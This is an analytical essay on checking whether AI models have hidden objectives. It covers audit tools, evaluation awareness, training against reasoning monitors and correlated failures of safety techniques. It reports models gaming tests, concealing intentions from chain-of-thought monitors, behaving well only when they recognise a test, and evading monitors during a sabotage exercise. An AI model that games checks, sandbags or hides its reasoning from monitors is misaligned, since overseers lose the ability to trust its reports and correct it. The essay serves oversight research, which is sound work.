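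Other tools are meant to make the activations readable. A *sparse autoencoder* separates them into a large number of features, many of which correspond to recognizable topics. In *AuditBench*, some models were secretly skeptical of AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs on one of these models. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8, because features related to AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. Two of the tools that used varied prompts succeeded in 15 runs each.

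On average, five internal tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit. On models trained more strongly not to confess, the tools lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues found that noisy tools could distract the agent from questions that would have worked.

### Training data

An auditor can also look for anything in training that might have taught a model an unwanted objective. This evidence does not depend on how the model behaves during the audit. For half of the models in *AuditBench*, 3,000 of the 6,000 training conversations demonstrated the hidden behavior. An auditor with access to those conversations could probably have found the behavior quickly, though the benchmark did not test this.

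The agent sometimes recovered clues about the data from the model. When it made one model write users' messages, many of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and discovered the favoritism. It succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on each of two such models, although none of the internal tools helped.

Real training data would be harder to audit because an objective may come from the scoring rather than from any text. In the OpenAI study that The Decoder describes, a model had to write a complex function but made it return "true", because the tests did not check whether the function worked. An auditor would have to examine the tests to find this problem. Anthropic's review of its training environments was this broader kind of audit.

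Training can also have effects that are hard to predict from the data. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, cite research in which training models to write insecure code made them behave badly in many unrelated areas. An auditor might notice the insecure code and still not expect the bad behavior in other areas.

### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognizes a test can behave well until the test is over, so evaluation awareness threatens every behavioral test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during one experimental training run. A year later, Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1 percent of samples at a very high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's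 rate was 50.6 percent. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehavior was not substantial evidence about its alignment.

If a model passes 300 tests without a violation, the verifier can usually say with 95 percent confidence that its violation rate is below 1 percent. But if the model recognized 50.6 percent of them as tests and would have behaved well in those regardless, only about 148 provide useful evidence, and the limit rises to 2 percent. If it recognized all of them, the tests provide no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

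The real share may be higher than the measured one, because a model can recognize a test without writing that it has. OpenAI uses the term *metagaming* for the broader habit of reasoning about grading and oversight, and warns that this reasoning may not remain visible. Evaluation awareness could also mislead a monitor that reads the model's reasoning or a probe that reads its activations, if they examine the model only during tests.

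OpenAI's measurements have a similar dependency, because its monitor judged misbehavior partly from the models' written reasoning. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of this improvement could come from Astra revealing less in its reasoning. That probably does not explain all of it, since a serious action such as deleting somebody's data is often visible without the reasoning. The difference also remained when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, but that exclusion relied on the written reasoning too.

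### Training against a monitor

If developers penalize a model whenever a monitor objects to its reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer misbehaving or by no longer writing about it. In the OpenAI study that The Decoder describes, the model learned to conceal its intentions and continued to exploit the same kinds of flaws. A verifier who looked only at the monitor would have seen steady improvement.

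A model's reasoning may become less revealing even if training never penalizes it directly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reviews evidence that training on final outputs alone can have this effect, and that the effect can carry over to unfamiliar tasks. Learning from documents that describe how monitoring works can have a similar effect.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, propose countering this by rewarding *mutual information* between a model's reasoning and its output, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Suppose a model cheats on half of its programming tasks. Before reading its reasoning, a monitor faces one bit of uncertainty about each task, the same as for a coin toss. If the reasoning always reveals whether the model cheated, it provides one bit. If it looks the same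 in both cases, it provides none, and a monitor relying on it can only guess. Even when the information is there, a real monitor may fail to extract it.

In several test environments, this reward kept the reasoning informative even while the researchers trained the model against a monitor. The reward needs no labels, which would help if people cannot reliably identify bad behavior. *Monitorability Is Trainable* examines whether a similar method can restore monitorability after a model has lost it.

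### Shared labels

A probe and a text monitor can fail together if they learn from the same labels. Suppose reviewers label conversations as honest or deceptive, and mark every case of subtle flattery as honest. A probe trained on these labels learns to ignore the internal model activity that goes with flattery, and a text classifier learns to ignore the wording. The reviewers' mistake affects both monitors even though they use different inputs.

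The table is an original analysis of how these three causes could affect each signal.

| Shared cause | Behavior in tests | Written reasoning | Activations | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | Yes | Yes, during tests | Possibly, during tests | No |
| Training against a monitor | Yes, if it targets behavior | Yes | Possibly | No, and an audit could reveal it |
| The same faulty labels | Yes, if a classifier grades the tests | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a classifier searches the data |

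An audit of training data avoids the first two causes, but it has the least published evidence of any signal, and an outside verifier usually cannot see the data.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai apply the same kind of analysis to the methods that developers use to make models safe. The seven techniques they examine include training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI system, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. The others are debates between AI systems, changing a model's internal activity, building up a capable system from tasks that a person has divided into smaller parts (iterated amplification), and building a system that explains the world without pursuing goals (Scientist AI). For each technique, Dung and Mai ask whether seven conditions could make it fail:

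| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety | 2 | 1 |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4 | 1 |
| Models pretend to be aligned from early in training | 4 | 0 |
| AI systems collude with one another | 3 | 1 |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehavior | 4 | 0 |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | 4 | 0 |
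| Models generalize from safety training in dangerous ways | 6 | 0 |

Human ratings, AI ratings and weaker supervisors fit most easily into current training, but they share five of the seven conditions. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three alone is very risky. They recommend research on combining debate with changes to internal activity, because between them the two avoid nearly all the conditions.

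The paper describes its analysis as exploratory, and some entries are debatable. For example, it marks iterated amplification as safe from pretended alignment and collusion in its table, but says in its text that the method may be prone to both. The analysis also leaves out monitoring and safety tests, so its counts do not apply to the four signals above.

### From shared conditions to correlated failure

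A condition that weakens several techniques makes them more likely to fail together, for the same reason that difficult inputs made separately written programs fail together. But Dung and Mai count a condition as a failure mode if it creates a "non-negligible chance" of failure, which could mean 12 percent or 90 percent. The increase in joint failures depends on how often the condition occurs and how much it weakens each technique.

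Suppose a condition holds in 20 percent of cases and two techniques each fail in 10 percent of all cases. Suppose also that their failures are independent of each other both when the condition holds and when it doesn't.

| Failure rate without the condition | Failure rate with it | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | 12% | 1.01% |
| 0% | 50% | 5% |

If the techniques were independent, they would fail together 1 percent of the time. The condition barely matters in the first row but makes joint failure five times as likely in the second. Both rows would look the same in Dung and Mai's table.

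Two techniques listed under the same failure condition may also fail in different circumstances. Training on human ratings may fail when a model becomes too capable for people to judge, while supervision by a weaker model may fail when one generation of models is far more capable than the last. If capabilities rose far beyond human level in small steps, the first method might fail and the second might still work. Techniques with no listed condition in common could also fail together, because they could share a condition that is missing from the list. The analysis is a good way to find pairs of techniques to test, but it cannot show how often they would fail together.

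### Whether internal and external signals differ enough

Combining internal and external signals is reasonable because a model may have less control over its activations than over its words. A probe might therefore catch a lie that a text monitor misses. In the sandbagging game, probes correctly flagged a model that could not be reliably identified from transcripts.

The same game also shows the limits of this diversity, because a single cause produced false alarms in both kinds of signal. Its designers gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, which made innocent transcripts look suspicious and also set off the probes. In *AuditBench*, internal tools were also of limited use, helping mainly with models that were already easy to audit.

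The evidence for combining written reasoning with actions is stronger. OpenAI told Astra to complete a coding task while secretly carrying out sabotage, such as disabling monitoring. Astra often evaded monitors given only its reasoning, but almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that was also given its actions. OpenAI's production system did less well, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering its highest level of alert. Actions and reasoning are both external signals, so this test does not show how much a probe would add.

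### An experiment to measure joint misses

To find out how often the signals fail together, researchers could give four teams the same set of models, some with planted objectives and some without. Each team would use only one signal, different from the other teams', without seeing the others' results. The researchers would count the models that every team missed and compare the total with the number expected if the misses were independent. They could repeat the experiment after training the models against one team's monitor, to see whether the other three signals also got worse.

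*AuditBench* already provides suitable models, but its published results do not isolate the signals because the agent could always chat. The results still allow a rough calculation for two of the tools. The table compares ordinary chat with chat plus test results from Petri. The last column assumes that, for each behavior, misses in separate runs are independent.

| Hidden behavior | Missed with chat | Missed with Petri's results | Both miss |
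|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 73.4% | 35.9% | 26.4% |
| Withholding information to protect animals | 6.3% | 42.2% | 2.6% |
| Average | 39.8% | 39.1% | 14.5% |

Multiplying the two average miss rates gives 15.6 percent, so this pair does slightly better than independent tools would. Chat is weak on the first behavior, where Petri's results help, and strong on the second, where they hinder. But Sheshadri and colleagues chose these two behaviors because the tools differed on them, and the figure for all 14 behaviors could be much worse.

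A full experiment would need many models. If at least one team caught the planted objective in each of 56 models, the joint miss rate (how often every team misses the objective) would be below about 5 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This bound assumes the 56 models are independent, although they contain only 14 behaviors. If models with the same behavior always gave the same result, the bound would be about 19 percent.

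The result would also apply only to planted objectives. *AuditBench*'s models learned their behaviors in brief extra training, which tends to change a small and fairly readable part of a network. An objective that developed gradually over a long training run might be spread more widely and be harder to find. Researchers could approximate that case by training models with flawed scoring and letting an objective develop, but then they would not know for certain what objective the model had learned.
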